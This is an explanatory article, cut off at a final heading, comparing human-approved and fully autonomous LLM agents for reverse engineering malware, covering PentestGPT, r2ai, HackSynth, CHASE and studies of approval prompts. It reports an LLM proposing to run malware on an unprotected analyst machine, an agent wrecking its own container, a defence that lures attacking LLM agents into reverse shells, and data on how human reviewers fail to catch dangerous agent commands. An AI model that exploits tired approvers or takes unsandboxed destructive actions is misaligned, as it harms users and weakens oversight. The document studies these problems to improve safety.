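# Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous designs for LLM agents that analyse programs by reading and running them

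## What hybrid analysis agents do and how the two designs differ

A hybrid analysis agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM) that studies a compiled program by both reading its code and running it. This is a form of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts reverse-engineer suspicious files to learn what they would do to a machine, and security researchers reverse-engineer commercial software to look for flaws. Analysts call the program under study the sample, and they must assume it may be hostile.

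Reverse engineering is slow because a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, discards much of what made the source readable, including names, types and design intent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI methods for compiled programs, treats that loss as irreversible and describes practical work as still heavily dependent on experts who reconcile incomplete evidence. Hybrid analysis agents take over part of that work, and they come in two designs. In one, a person runs or approves the commands that the LLM proposes. In the other, software carries out the whole analysis and no person acts during the run.

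### What reading misses and what running misses

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Its central tool is the decompiler, which turns machine code into approximate, readable source code. Most agents use either Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency publishes, or the commercial IDA Pro. In *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) found that all the existing agents they examined analyse compiled programs from decompiled code, not raw bytes.

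Dynamic analysis means observing a program while it runs. A debugger pauses the program at points the analyst chooses, called breakpoints, and shows its memory and its registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. A sandbox is an isolated machine or container in which a sample can run with limited harm. It can log what the sample tries to do, such as opening files or making network connections. Hybrid analysis combines static and dynamic analysis, and Radey and colleagues call any agent with tools for both a hybrid analysis agent. Every agent they found that used dynamic analysis also read the code.

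A small invented sample shows why. It decrypts a network address, checks how much time has passed since it started, and then tries to contact the address. Decompiled and tidied up, it might look like this:

```
start   = current_time()
address = decrypt(stored_bytes, key)
if current_time() - start > 2 seconds:
    exit()
connect(address)
```

The time check is meant to detect analysts. The first two lines take a few milliseconds on an ordinary machine, so a delay of more than two seconds suggests that somebody has paused the program to inspect it.

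An analyst who only reads this sample can see its whole structure, including the early exit and the attempt to connect, but not the address. The file stores the address as encrypted bytes, and the readable version exists only in memory, after the second line has run. With patience, the analyst could decrypt it by hand if the key is in the file. If the sample builds its key from something on the victim's machine, such as the computer's name, the file alone isn't enough to decrypt the address.

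Real samples are harder to read than five clean lines, often because their authors have obfuscated them, that is, rearranged the code to hide how it works without changing what it does. Radey and colleagues cite a test by Tan and colleagues in which two common forms of obfuscation, flattening the program's branching structure and adding fake branches, each cut the success rate of LLM decompilation by more than 70%. Reading code also uses many tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes). In a study by Udeshi and colleagues, which the same paper cites, each of five models used between 100 million and 500 million tokens to summarise the differences between versions of 104 programs, even after the researchers had removed the parts that matched exactly.

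Running the invented sample without reading it gives a different partial picture. At full speed in a sandbox, the sample decrypts the address, passes its own time check and tries to connect. The log shows one attempted connection to one address, but not that the sample measured the time. If somebody pauses the sample in a debugger and two seconds go by, it exits without connecting to anything. An observer who does not know about the time check may well conclude that the program is harmless.

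*SoK* compares the two methods by coverage. Static analysis reaches the whole program, including paths that may never run, but its results are uncertain wherever optimisation or obfuscation has obscured the code. Dynamic analysis shows what the program did, but only for the inputs and environment of that run. Each method can guide the other. With the invented sample, the analyst first reads the code to find where decryption ends, then sets a breakpoint there. When the sample stops, the address is readable in memory, so the later time check doesn't prevent the analyst from learning where the sample connects. A run can also expose code that the sample unpacks only while it is running, which the analyst then examines in the decompiler.

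### From proposed command to output

An LLM only produces text and cannot start a debugger, so every agent needs something around the model that runs the commands it proposes and returns the output. For the invented sample, the model might first propose decompiling the main function. The resulting code is added to the model's context, the text on which it bases its next output. Next, the model proposes a breakpoint after the decryption routine, the debugger reports that the sample has stopped there, and a third command prints the memory that holds the address. The model then either writes up a finding or proposes another command.

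Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe this as an observe-reason-act cycle. They review 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, and in 80% of them the agent revises its next step based on what it has just observed. *DebugHarness* (2026) applies the cycle to a related task, repairing memory errors in C and C++ source code. The system first parses a crash report, identifies the class of error and adds matching troubleshooting advice to the model's instructions. The model then repeatedly forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it, with debugger output and compiler warnings added to its context after each phase, until a patch passes validation against the input that triggers the crash. Unlike an agent analysing a compiled sample, this model can read the source code.

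Each turn of the cycle requires a call to the model, so debuggers designed for people suit agents poorly. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) points out that these debuggers advance line by line through small commands, such as "next" to execute one line and "print" to show one variable. A person types these almost without thinking, but an agent working this way needs many model calls for dynamic analysis. The paper argues that this is one reason why earlier debugging agents could hardly be fully autonomous and instead relied on human guidance or assumed that someone had already written good test cases.

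A person can also take part in the cycle after the agent proposes a command and before the command runs. That person's role varies considerably.

### One distinction, tested on its own examples

Radey and colleagues divide hybrid agents into two kinds. In human-in-the-loop systems, people carry out the agent's instructions and check that they are feasible and secure. In fully autonomous systems, no person takes part, and a group of agents does all the reasoning by communicating with one another.

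Their main example of a human-in-the-loop agent is PentestGPT, a system by Deng and colleagues for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They write that the person in PentestGPT serves "solely as an executor" and strictly follows the LLM's suggestions. This meets only half of their definition, because someone who strictly follows suggestions does not verify that they are safe.

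A human in the loop may be an executor, who runs the LLM's commands and returns their output without judging them, or an approver, who reads each command first and can allow, edit or refuse it. Only the approver adds a safety check. Suppose the LLM proposes to run the invented sample with the network switched on. An executor would run the command, and the sample would contact whoever controls the address. A competent approver would first disconnect the sandbox from the network. The attempted connection would then fail, but the log would still record the address.

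Nie and colleagues describe PentestGPT differently, saying that the human can guide the testing and may execute or validate the steps the agent proposes. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because a person at a keyboard can always decline to type a command. But they show that the label "human-in-the-loop" doesn't specify whether anybody checks the commands, which is what matters most when the sample is hostile.

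The definition of full autonomy also has a gap, because taken literally it requires several agents that communicate. A single LLM with a debugger and no human supervision would then be neither human-in-the-loop nor fully autonomous, although it is plainly autonomous. Nie and colleagues classify 54% of the systems in their review as single-agent.

Another problem is that PentestGPT and HackSynth, the paper's example of complete automation, fit its scope poorly. Radey and colleagues cover only programs on the same machine as the agent and exclude any task that requires networking. HackSynth, built by Muzsai and colleagues, is also a penetration-testing agent. One LLM module plans commands and another summarises the results. Muzsai and colleagues tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. HackSynth can issue any command that its Linux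 container accepts, so it could in principle call a decompiler and then a debugger, but this is weak evidence about how well such a design analyses a compiled sample.

Mantis, which the paper also lists under hybrid approaches, does not belong there because it neither reads nor runs samples. Pasquini and colleagues designed it to defend against attacking LLM agents. Its "static" part is a passive defence that misdirects the attacker, and its "dynamic" part is an active defence that lures the attacking LLM into opening a reverse shell, a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

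CTF-Dojo, an environment for training security agents on capture-the-flag challenges, fits much better. Its agent builds on EnIGMA+, which can read code with Ghidra and run it with GDB, the GNU debugger. Radey and colleagues found four debugger commands in EnIGMA+. One sets a breakpoint, one continues execution, one steps forward, and the fourth passes any GDB command to the debugger, so having only four commands restricts the agent very little.

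### Who plans, approves, runs and interprets

These systems are better classified by who or what does each job than by whether a human is present. The jobs are planning the next step, approving it, running it and interpreting the output. A person who redirects the analysis, for example by telling the agent to stop studying the decryption routine and look at what follows the connection, acts as a guide and shares in the planning. Either a person or a controller, meaning ordinary code with no LLM in it, can decide which proposed commands run.

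The table applies these questions to five systems. The entries for HackSynth and EnIGMA+ follow Radey and colleagues, those for ClearAgent and Cognitive SOC follow Nie and colleagues, and the PentestGPT entry draws on both. ClearAgent searches compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Cognitive SOC handles alerts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. It does not analyse samples, but the table includes it because it gives a person real authority to approve.

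| System | Works on | Plans | Approves | Runs | Interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Penetration-testing targets | LLM, perhaps with a human guide | Nobody or the person, depending on the account | Person | LLM |
| HackSynth | Capture-the-flag challenges | LLM | Nobody | Software, in a container | LLM |
| EnIGMA+ | Capture-the-flag challenges | LLM | Nobody | Software, through GDB and other tools | LLM |
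| ClearAgent | Compiled programs | LLM | No person | Software, through binary-analysis tools | LLM, which tries concrete inputs to confirm a suspected bug |
| Cognitive SOC | Security alerts | LLM agents | Human analyst, before a response | Software, for gathering evidence | LLM agents draft an account, analyst decides |

PentestGPT is the standard example of human involvement, but if the person's only role is to run the commands, it differs from the standard example of automation in just that one of the four jobs. In both, an LLM chooses the command and an LLM reads the result.

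The same columns help in judging published results. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 48 papers and found that studies make such different assumptions about the analyst's role that it is hard to assess what a model can do independently of the expert. An LLM's success rate measures something quite different when the user only typed its commands than when the user kept steering it away from dead ends.

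### How common human involvement is

Nie and colleagues classified the 100 papers in their study by workflow and labelled 95% fully autonomous. They labelled 8% human-on-the-loop, meaning that a person monitors, reviews or approves high-level outcomes; 5% human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person must act at particular points; and 3% collaborative. The total is 111% because a paper can have several labels. PentestGPT, for example, has all three that involve a person.

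The three small figures match the eight, five and three papers that the review cites for them, or 13 different papers without duplicates. The large figure does not match, because the text cites only 44 papers as fully autonomous, and five of those also have a human label. That leaves 48 papers with no workflow label in the text. The list of 44 may be a selection, or the review may have counted a paper as autonomous whenever the paper mentioned no human, which would break the review's stated rule of recording only what a paper explicitly describes. Either way, the 95% figure is doubtful evidence for an argument.

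Even the count of 13 is probably low. In a separate passage on how agents handle uncertainty, the review lists four papers with checkpoints at which a human approves, verifies or guides the agent's work. Two of them appear under none of the human workflow labels, and one of these, an NVIDIA system for triaging published vulnerabilities, is on the fully autonomous list. Adding both brings the total to 15 papers in 100 with some human role during the work. The review is also limited by its exclusion of studies available only as preprints.

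Most papers in the review concern source code, networks or alerts. Five take compiled programs as input and four give the agent a debugger, but only two do both. One is ClearAgent, and the other is labelled both fully autonomous and human-in-the-loop. Two papers are too few to show which design is more common for hybrid analysis of compiled programs.

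## Putting a person in the loop to run or approve commands

In PentestGPT, a person runs every command the LLM proposes. r2ai, a malware analysis tool, runs the commands itself, but only after a person has read and approved each one. Both systems are human-in-the-loop, but they would handle a dangerous command very differently.

### PentestGPT's loop

Before building PentestGPT, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how well the LLMs of the time could attack 13 practice machines. Certified penetration testers carried out the models' instructions and typed the results back. The testers had to run each command unaltered, even if they saw an obvious mistake in it, and report the output without comment, so that the score reflected the model's ability and not their own.

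Radey and colleagues call the person in PentestGPT an executor, which describes the person's role in this test procedure. The finished tool gives its user more freedom, which is why Nie and colleagues describe the user as a possible guide. Even in the test, the testers made small exceptions to their rule. They corrected a model's command options if only an older version of the tool accepted them. When a model called for a graphical program, they operated it using their own expertise and described the screen in words.

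The models' most common failure was losing track of earlier results. They also tended to pursue whatever they had found most recently until they got stuck. PentestGPT therefore divides the work among three modules, each with its own LLM session:

- The reasoning module keeps the overall plan and chooses the next task.
- The generation module turns that task into exact commands.
- The parsing module condenses long output before the reasoning module reads it.

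The plan takes the form of a task tree. Formally, this is a pair (N, A), where N is a set of nodes arranged in a tree and A gives each node a set of attributes, such as a status of "completed" or "to-do". The reasoning module stores the tree as an indented list in ordinary language, so an LLM can read and update it. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The person states the goal, and the reasoning module writes a first version of the tree.
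2. The reasoning module looks at the unfinished leaves, meaning the lowest-level tasks, and picks the most promising one.
3. The generation module opens a fresh session for that task. It first expands the task into detailed steps, then turns each step into a terminal command or a description of what to click.
4. The person runs the command and returns the output, labelling it as tool output, a web page or source code.
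5. The parsing module condenses the output.
6. The reasoning module updates the tree and checks that only leaves have changed. If the update altered anything higher up, the LLM has to redo it.

Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a practice machine called Carrier. The tree first listed three open ports, the numbered points where a machine accepts network connections, and one available task, scanning the services behind them. After the person ran the scan and returned the result, the tree held two new tasks, scanning the web service and checking the remote login service for known flaws. The reasoning module chose the web service because such services are often more vulnerable, and the generation module proposed a command for a common web scanner.

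The tree was the most important part. When Deng and colleagues removed the reasoning module, the system completed only 53.6% of the sub-tasks the full version did, fewer than GPT-4 completed on its own. Removing the parsing module made little difference.

The check on the leaves catches an LLM that accidentally rewrites the whole plan. It doesn't verify that new entries are true, and none of the three modules checks whether a command is safe, so any safety check is left to the person.

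The user can also question or correct the plan through a feature called active feedback. Questions go to a separate session that holds a copy of the tree, so asking them does not disturb the analysis. The tree changes only if the user explicitly asks for it. With the invented sample from the previous section, a user could act as a guide by deleting the task "work out the decryption routine" and adding "read the address from memory after decryption".

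PentestGPT did poorly on compiled programs. In a capture-the-flag competition that Deng and colleagues used as a further test, it failed all five attempts at each of the four reverse-engineering challenges. It was using GPT-4 in 2023, so this result is little evidence of what the same loop could do with a current model.

### What an executor adds and what gets through

A person who only carries out the model's instructions can operate graphical programs, describe images for it, and work on machines that have no connection to the LLM. However, the agent can then go no faster than the person can type. Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, call human execution the bottleneck that their own later, automated system removed. They also credit the people in PentestGPT with validating output and correcting strategy. Active feedback allows both,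 but the original test procedure prohibited them.

In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran the old PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, as a baseline for a newer autonomous version. The operator ran the proposed commands and returned the full output, but did not choose actions, correct the model or change the plan. The system broke into the easiest of three machines in all five trials, but on the other two machines it stalled in all three trials.

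In one of the stalled trials, the agent extracted an address from a compiled program it had found on the target machine. The address was the path of a page on the target's web server, but the agent took it for a location in memory and spent the rest of the trial tracing the program in a debugger. In another trial, the password was the name of a file, but the agent tried the decoy text inside the file and then guessed at logins for about ten rounds.

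The operator saw all of this output but had instructions not to comment. An experienced analyst who was free to speak might have recommended opening the address in a browser. Lovelace and colleagues did not test that, and three stalls are a small sample, but in each the transcript already contained a finding that suggested a next step. In the original experiment, Deng and colleagues recorded 55 cases of invalid commands and 40 of misread scan results among the causes of failed trials. Expert testers could presumably have caught some of these if the rules had let them.

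The same obedience means that a pure executor will run a dangerous command as readily as a harmless one.

### r2ai and the refused debug session

r2ai gives the person the authority that a pure executor lacks. It is an extension for Radare2, a set of command-line tools for reverse engineering, and Apvrille and Nakov (2025), in *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, used it to study recent Linux malware. It has two modes. In direct mode, the analyst makes a single request, such as "decompile this function", and r2ai passes the request and the relevant code to an LLM. In automatic mode, the LLM can propose a series of actions using four tools.

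| Tool | What it runs |
|---|---|
| r2cmd | Any Radare2 command, from displaying a function to starting the debugger |
| execute_binary | A compiled program on the analyst's machine |
| run_python | A Python program that the LLM has written |
| execute_js | A JavaScript program, using an engine built into Radare2 |

An automatic session starts with the analyst's question, a list of the sample's functions and a description of the four tools. The LLM replies with a request to use one of the tools, and r2ai displays the proposed command. The analyst can allow, refuse or edit the command, and can edit any line of a program the LLM has written. r2ai then runs the approved version and adds the output to the LLM's context. The LLM receives text such as machine instructions and function names, but not the sample file itself.

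The Python tool is most useful for encrypted text. The LLM reads the sample's decryption routine, writes its own version in Python and fixes it using any error messages. For the invented sample, this could reveal the network address without running the sample, if the key is in the file.

A setting limits the number of rounds in case the LLM never reaches an answer. One of Apvrille and Nakov's examples sets the limit at 100, but they advise 15. If the LLM has not answered by then, they find it better to rewrite the question.

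All four tools run on the analyst's own computer. Apvrille and Nakov worried that a non-malicious LLM might mistake that computer for a sandbox and, for example, erase the disk. They then saw a real case in which an LLM analysing Linux malware tried to open a debug session through r2cmd, and the person reviewing the commands rejected the command. Debugging would have run the malware on the analyst's computer and might have infected it.

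The LLM had proposed an ordinary step in dynamic analysis. The command was dangerous only because it would run on a machine that was not a sandbox, which the reviewer knew.

### Approving a line or approving a tool

Apvrille and Nakov contrast r2ai's prompts with the permission dialogs common in systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLMs to tools. In one demonstration they cite, Claude needed a Ghidra tool that searches for functions by name. The dialog named the tool and let the user allow or deny it, but not inspect or edit the details of the request.

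Tool-wide approval is probably enough for a tool that only searches for names. But the refused debug session was requested through r2cmd, which the LLM also uses to list functions and display code. An analyst who had approved all uses of r2cmd after seeing it do several harmless things would have approved the debugger as well. Approving a whole tool is only as safe as the most dangerous thing the tool can do. EnIGMA+ has a similar tool, a debugger command that passes anything to GDB.

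Line-by-line approval also lets the analyst keep the useful part of an unsafe command. If a Python program correctly decrypts the address but its last line tries to connect to it, the analyst can delete that line and run the rest. With a tool-wide dialog, the only safe option is to refuse the whole program.

Apvrille and Nakov concede that approving every command may seem cumbersome but conclude that it is the only way to go for malware analysis. That conclusion is too strong for their evidence, which is one incident on a machine where the reviewer was the only protection. If the LLM had made the same request inside a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, an analyst who approved it would probably only have had to reset the machine. Their case is much stronger for analysts who work without such isolation.

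### What r2ai cost and delivered in early 2025

With the models and prices of early 2025, an analyst who used r2ai all day spent at most $1 to $2 in direct mode. Automatic mode easily reached $7 to $10, or more if the analyst did not control it, because it takes several rounds and usually sends a larger context. Apvrille and Nakov recommend limiting the number of rounds, sending only the relevant functions and clearing the context after each conversation.

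To judge quality, they compared their own r2ai-assisted analyses of three Linux samples with reports that other researchers had published without AI help. The results were similar or better overall, but uneven:

- On Devura, the LLM worked out the format of the program's arguments, which the published report had not mentioned.
- On Goldoon, it explained the encryption more fully but got an important web address wrong. The malware encrypts the name of the processor type before adding it to the address, and the LLM reported the name unencrypted.
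- On RudeDevil, both analyses were excellent, although the LLM's decryption program needed several attempts and corrections.

With another sample, the LLM made up two commands that it said the malware accepted. The analyst noticed only because the LLM gave inconsistent answers to different questions, and then checked the machine instructions. Approving each command before it ran would not have prevented this error, because safe commands can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

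Apvrille and Nakov estimate that r2ai cut the work on Devura from 3–4 days to 2, on Goldoon from 4–5 days to 2–4, and on RudeDevil from 5–6 days to 3–4. They estimated the human-only times from their own experience and warn that any figure could be off by a day. Their conservative estimate of the saving on Goldoon is half a day, so r2ai may have saved no time there.

They also conclude that the LLM could not work without constant guidance from an experienced analyst. They got their best results with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced, so that conclusion may no longer hold. The analyst in these tests also chose the questions, checked the answers and knew when to be suspicious, which is much more than approving commands.

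### Directing the analysis instead of approving each step

In a more recent setup, the analyst directs the investigation while an agent runs most of the commands. *Using AI Agents to Analyze Malware on REMnux*, by Lenny Zeltser, describes an MCP server that connects AI agents to more than 200 of the tools in REMnux, the Linux malware analysis toolkit he created. The analyst might ask whether a program contacts a remote server, then decide what to pursue next. The agent plans the work, runs the tools and interprets the output.

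The server supplies some of the knowledge that an experienced analyst would otherwise have to add. It recommends tools for each file type and adds context to their output. For example, one tool flags programs that use the Windows function GetProcAddress, and the server adds a note that most Windows programs use it. The note makes the agent less likely to treat the function as a sign of malice.

Approval is much coarser here than in r2ai, because a single request to analyse a Windows program at standard depth runs about 16 tools. Analysts can see the plan first by using a separate function that recommends tools without running them. The server also has a tool that runs any command, so approving that tool as a whole would carry the same risk as approving r2cmd.

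Zeltser relies mainly on isolation for safety. REMnux runs in a disposable virtual machine or container, and if a sample does something unexpected, the analyst discards the environment and starts again. The analyst can then concentrate on the findings, which Zeltser says to treat as hypotheses to be checked. If the analyst uses an external AI service, the sample stays on REMnux, but text extracted from it goes to the company that runs the LLM and may include a victim's data.

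### Why approval fails

An approver improves safety only by refusing or correcting bad commands. The best measurements of how often people do this come from software development, where coding agents ask permission to run commands much as r2ai does.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people were careless.

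The later post describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Malware analysts may well do better because they expect trouble. But even the early refusal rate was low, and an analyst's attention would probably also decline after dozens of routine approvals.

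*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline in attention over a longer period. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved, so habit may not explain the whole change.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes sessions with hundreds of prompts. It links 105 of the 290 reports it analysed to problems with user review, and in 80 of these the agent had acted under automatic approval. A less obvious way to avoid prompts is to create a rule that approves commands in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule for some shell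 commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. An analyst with a rule that broad would never see the decryption program that an agent had written, or notice if its last line connected to the attacker's server.

Other approval prompts fail because the reviewer can't tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever is in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while some only ask "Allow this action?" In malware analysis, even the full command may not tell the reviewer much, because `./sample` looks the same whether the sample prints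 a greeting or encrypts the disk.

Human review also depends on the reviewer's knowledge, and a person who needs an LLM to choose a command will often lack the expertise to know when to refuse it. This concern applies to PentestGPT, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues praise for opening penetration testing to people with limited background.

Even experts may check too little because they trust the machine, a tendency called automation bias. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. An analyst trying to understand decompiled code while prompts keep appearing is in that position.

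Wu and colleagues also surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. The data were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but the survey gives little support to the idea that warning people about the dangers will make them read the prompts.

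One option is to ask for approval less often. A simulation of tired approvers in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggests that this helps only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter. The simulation had to assume how quickly people tire, so it is better evidence for this general point than for any particular number of prompts.

Another answer is to ask people to approve plans, which they find easier to judge than individual commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have concerned the plan's quality and not its safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. An analyst could approve a plan such as "find the decryption routine, then pause the sample after it with the network disconnected", and the agent would then need new approval only to depart from it.

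Experienced users seem to be moving away from approving single steps. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they let the agent work for longer but interrupt it more often. This can work well when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it doesn't help against a command that does its damage in the first second, such as starting malware on an unprotected machine.

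### What an approval request should show

Suppose the agent wants to pause the invented sample after decryption and read the address. A request that only asked "Allow the agent to use the debugger?" would leave out nearly everything the approver needs. A better one might look like this:

```
Command:     gdb -batch -ex 'break *0x401a3c' -ex run -ex 'x/s $rax' ./sample
Runs on:     virtual machine "lab-2", network disconnected, snapshot saved 14:05
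Can change:  any file in lab-2; restoring the snapshot undoes this
Reason:      read the decrypted address before the sample tries to connect
```

The command starts the sample, stops it just after the decryption routine and prints the text it finds there. The approver should see the command exactly as it will run. If the command runs a script, the request should include the script too, or the approver will face the `setup.py` problem.

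The line about the machine would have mattered most in the r2ai case. Even a tired reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the problem if "your own computer" appeared next to a command that runs malware.

The purpose of the analysis is to find out what an unknown sample changes, so an approval request can't list every change in advance. It can instead state what the machine allows the sample to reach and whether the analyst can undo the damage. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be reversed. Their participants also considered whether an action fitted the task, so the request should give a reason for the action.

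The controller should fill in the first three lines from the machine's actual settings. If the LLM filled them in, it could mistakenly report that it is running in a sandbox. Someone may also try to deceive the approver through the LLM's description. Only the reason has to come from the LLM, and the approver should treat it as an unverified claim.

An approval should cover only what the request showed. If the network was off when the analyst approved a command and comes back on before the command runs, the analyst needs to see a new request. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the analyst may only be tired.

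The reviewer needs more choices than yes or no, such as editing the command, which r2ai allows. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing refusal of one action from refusal of a whole approach. If the r2ai reviewer refuses only the debug session, the LLM may next propose running the malware on the same machine through execute_binary. The software can block that attempt without asking if the reviewer can rule out running the sample on that machine at all.

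## Replacing the person with communicating agents

If nobody acts during a run, software has to take over five jobs from the person. An analysis of the invented sample would involve all five:

- **Planning:** choosing to read the decryption routine before starting the program.
- **Checking commands:** making sure that the sample doesn't run on an unprotected machine.
- **Interpreting output:** recognising that the sample exited early because of its time check.
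- **Noticing a dead end:** giving up on decrypting the address by hand if the key comes from the victim's computer.
- **Deciding that the work is done:** stopping once the address is known, or continuing to look for a second one.

### Dividing the work between models

The simplest arrangement has two LLM modules, which Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2024), in *HackSynth*, call the planner and the summariser. They work in a loop:

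1. The planner reads a summary of everything that has happened so far and writes one shell command.
2. Software runs the command in a Linux container.
3. Software cuts the output to a fixed length, and the summariser merges what remains into the summary.
4. The planner reads the new summary and writes the next command. The loop ends when the agent finds the flag or has used 20 steps.

No step in this loop checks a command before it runs. The container and a firewall are meant to limit any damage. In one test, Muzsai and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes an LLM's choice of words more random. At the highest value, the agent always made its own container unusable before completing 100 challenges. They recommend a much lower temperature for real use.

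The summariser receives only the first 250 characters of each output on one benchmark and the first 500 on the other. Muzsai and colleagues chose these limits after testing two small models, which solved fewer challenges when given more text. The invented sample's five lines would fit in 250 characters, but most real decompiled functions would not. GDB normally opens with a copyright notice longer than that, so the summariser might never receive the debugger's results. A hybrid analysis agent would need a different way to shorten output.

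With GPT-4o, HackSynth solved 41 of 120 challenges from the training site PicoCTF and 32 of 80 from a similar site, OverTheWire. When the summary showed that an approach had failed, weaker models tended to repeat it, while stronger ones more often tried something else. Deciding when to stop was easy because a script can compare the agent's answer with the correct flag. Malware has no flag, so an agent analysing it has to judge for itself whether it has found enough.

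*CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) looks for malicious packages in PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. It gives planning to a separate agent, the Supervisor, which assigns tasks to two Workers. The Deobfuscator decodes hidden code and can run fragments of it in a sandbox, while the Web Researcher downloads files and looks up suspicious addresses. CHASE reads Python source code and doesn't run whole packages, so it is only a partial model for analysing compiled samples.

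One package in the test hid an encoded command in its installation script. The Supervisor first planned to decode the command and then investigate any web address it contained. The Deobfuscator returned the readable command, which downloaded a file from Dropbox. The Supervisor added the Dropbox address to the plan and removed a step it no longer needed. The Web Researcher then reported that seven security vendors had flagged the address as malicious. After another round of lookups, the Supervisor wrote its report.

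Two features of the design limit the spread of errors. Each agent receives a short prompt built from a shared record instead of the whole conversation, so one agent's false claim doesn't automatically enter every later prompt. Ordinary code also handles text that LLMs copy unreliably. For example, to check a downloaded file against a database of known malware, a single tool calculates the file's hash, a long identifying string, and looks it up, so the LLM never has to copy it.

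Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 benign packages. On the first attempt, it caught 492 of the malicious packages (98.4%) and timed out on the other eight. It wrongly flagged two of the 2,475 benign packages that it finished. When they repeated the analyses that had timed out, CHASE classified all of them correctly within three attempts. It ran openly available models on a single GPU and took a median of 4.5 minutes per package.

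These are very good results, but the test may have been easier than real use. The malicious packages came from a public collection, so the Web Researcher may have found already published warnings about them. CHASE reads only the file that runs during installation, the file that runs on import, and any files that the import file loads. Toda and Mori cite earlier research which found that 12.4% of malicious packages keep their harmful code elsewhere.

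In both false alarms, CHASE misclassified insecure code as malicious. In Toda and Mori's simplified example, a harmless package ran a second file to set its version number, and CHASE had no access to that file. A human analyst would probably have opened it. The timeouts happened because the Supervisor kept requesting unnecessary work, such as checking every dependency for vulnerabilities. Toda and Mori recommend that, in real use, human experts make the final decision based on CHASE's reports.

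### Asking another model

Dividing up the work doesn't ensure that anybody checks the conclusions. SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine* describes a pipeline for macOS malware in which agents review one another's claims. The pipeline only reads samples and never runs them. Its main purpose is to catch artefacts, meaning features of a tool's output that do not exist in the program itself. It works in three phases:

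1. Four agents work one after another, each with the output of a different tool: Radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. Each agent reads the earlier findings, accepts or rejects them, and adds its own.
2. The agents then review the claims again in a different order, and the IDA Pro agent gives the final verdict.
3. A report writer describes the surviving findings and gives the location in the code that supports each one.

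An LLM agent called the Orchestrator passes a shared document from one agent to the next. The document lists both accepted and rejected claims, and the agents are instructed to be highly sceptical.

The reviews caught several errors before they reached the report. Radare2 had displayed part of a server's address as `/api/req_res`, but Ghidra showed the correct text, `/api/req/res`. In another sample, what looked like a Tor address was ordinary text that the Go programming language adds to its programs. In a third case, an agent reported a nonexistent "download" command because of an artefact in Binary Ninja's output.

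SentinelOne gives only examples, so readers can't tell how many errors the reviews missed or how many correct findings they rejected. The first example depended on the agents having different data, since a second agent with only Radare2's output would have had little reason to question the underscore. All the agents run on Claude models, so they may share reasoning errors that a different decompiler wouldn't correct.

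The agents also do not reach their conclusions separately. In one sample, only the Ghidra agent found a set of hidden strings. The others confirmed the finding once they had to say whether the Ghidra agent was right or hallucinating. They may well have been right, but confirming a finding is easier than making it independently. SentinelOne describes the result as a cumulative chain of evidence, not as independent votes.

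A model's opinion is most useful for questions of meaning. A second LLM could point out that an early exit in a debugger doesn't mean the sample is harmless, which would be hard to express as a general rule. But asking a model is a poor way to check simple facts. In SentinelOne's early runs, the scripts that extracted data printed "Analysis complete" even when the tool had failed. The agent then interpreted an empty file and produced nonsense. SentinelOne fixed this by making the scripts stop and report an error.

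### Enforcing a rule in code

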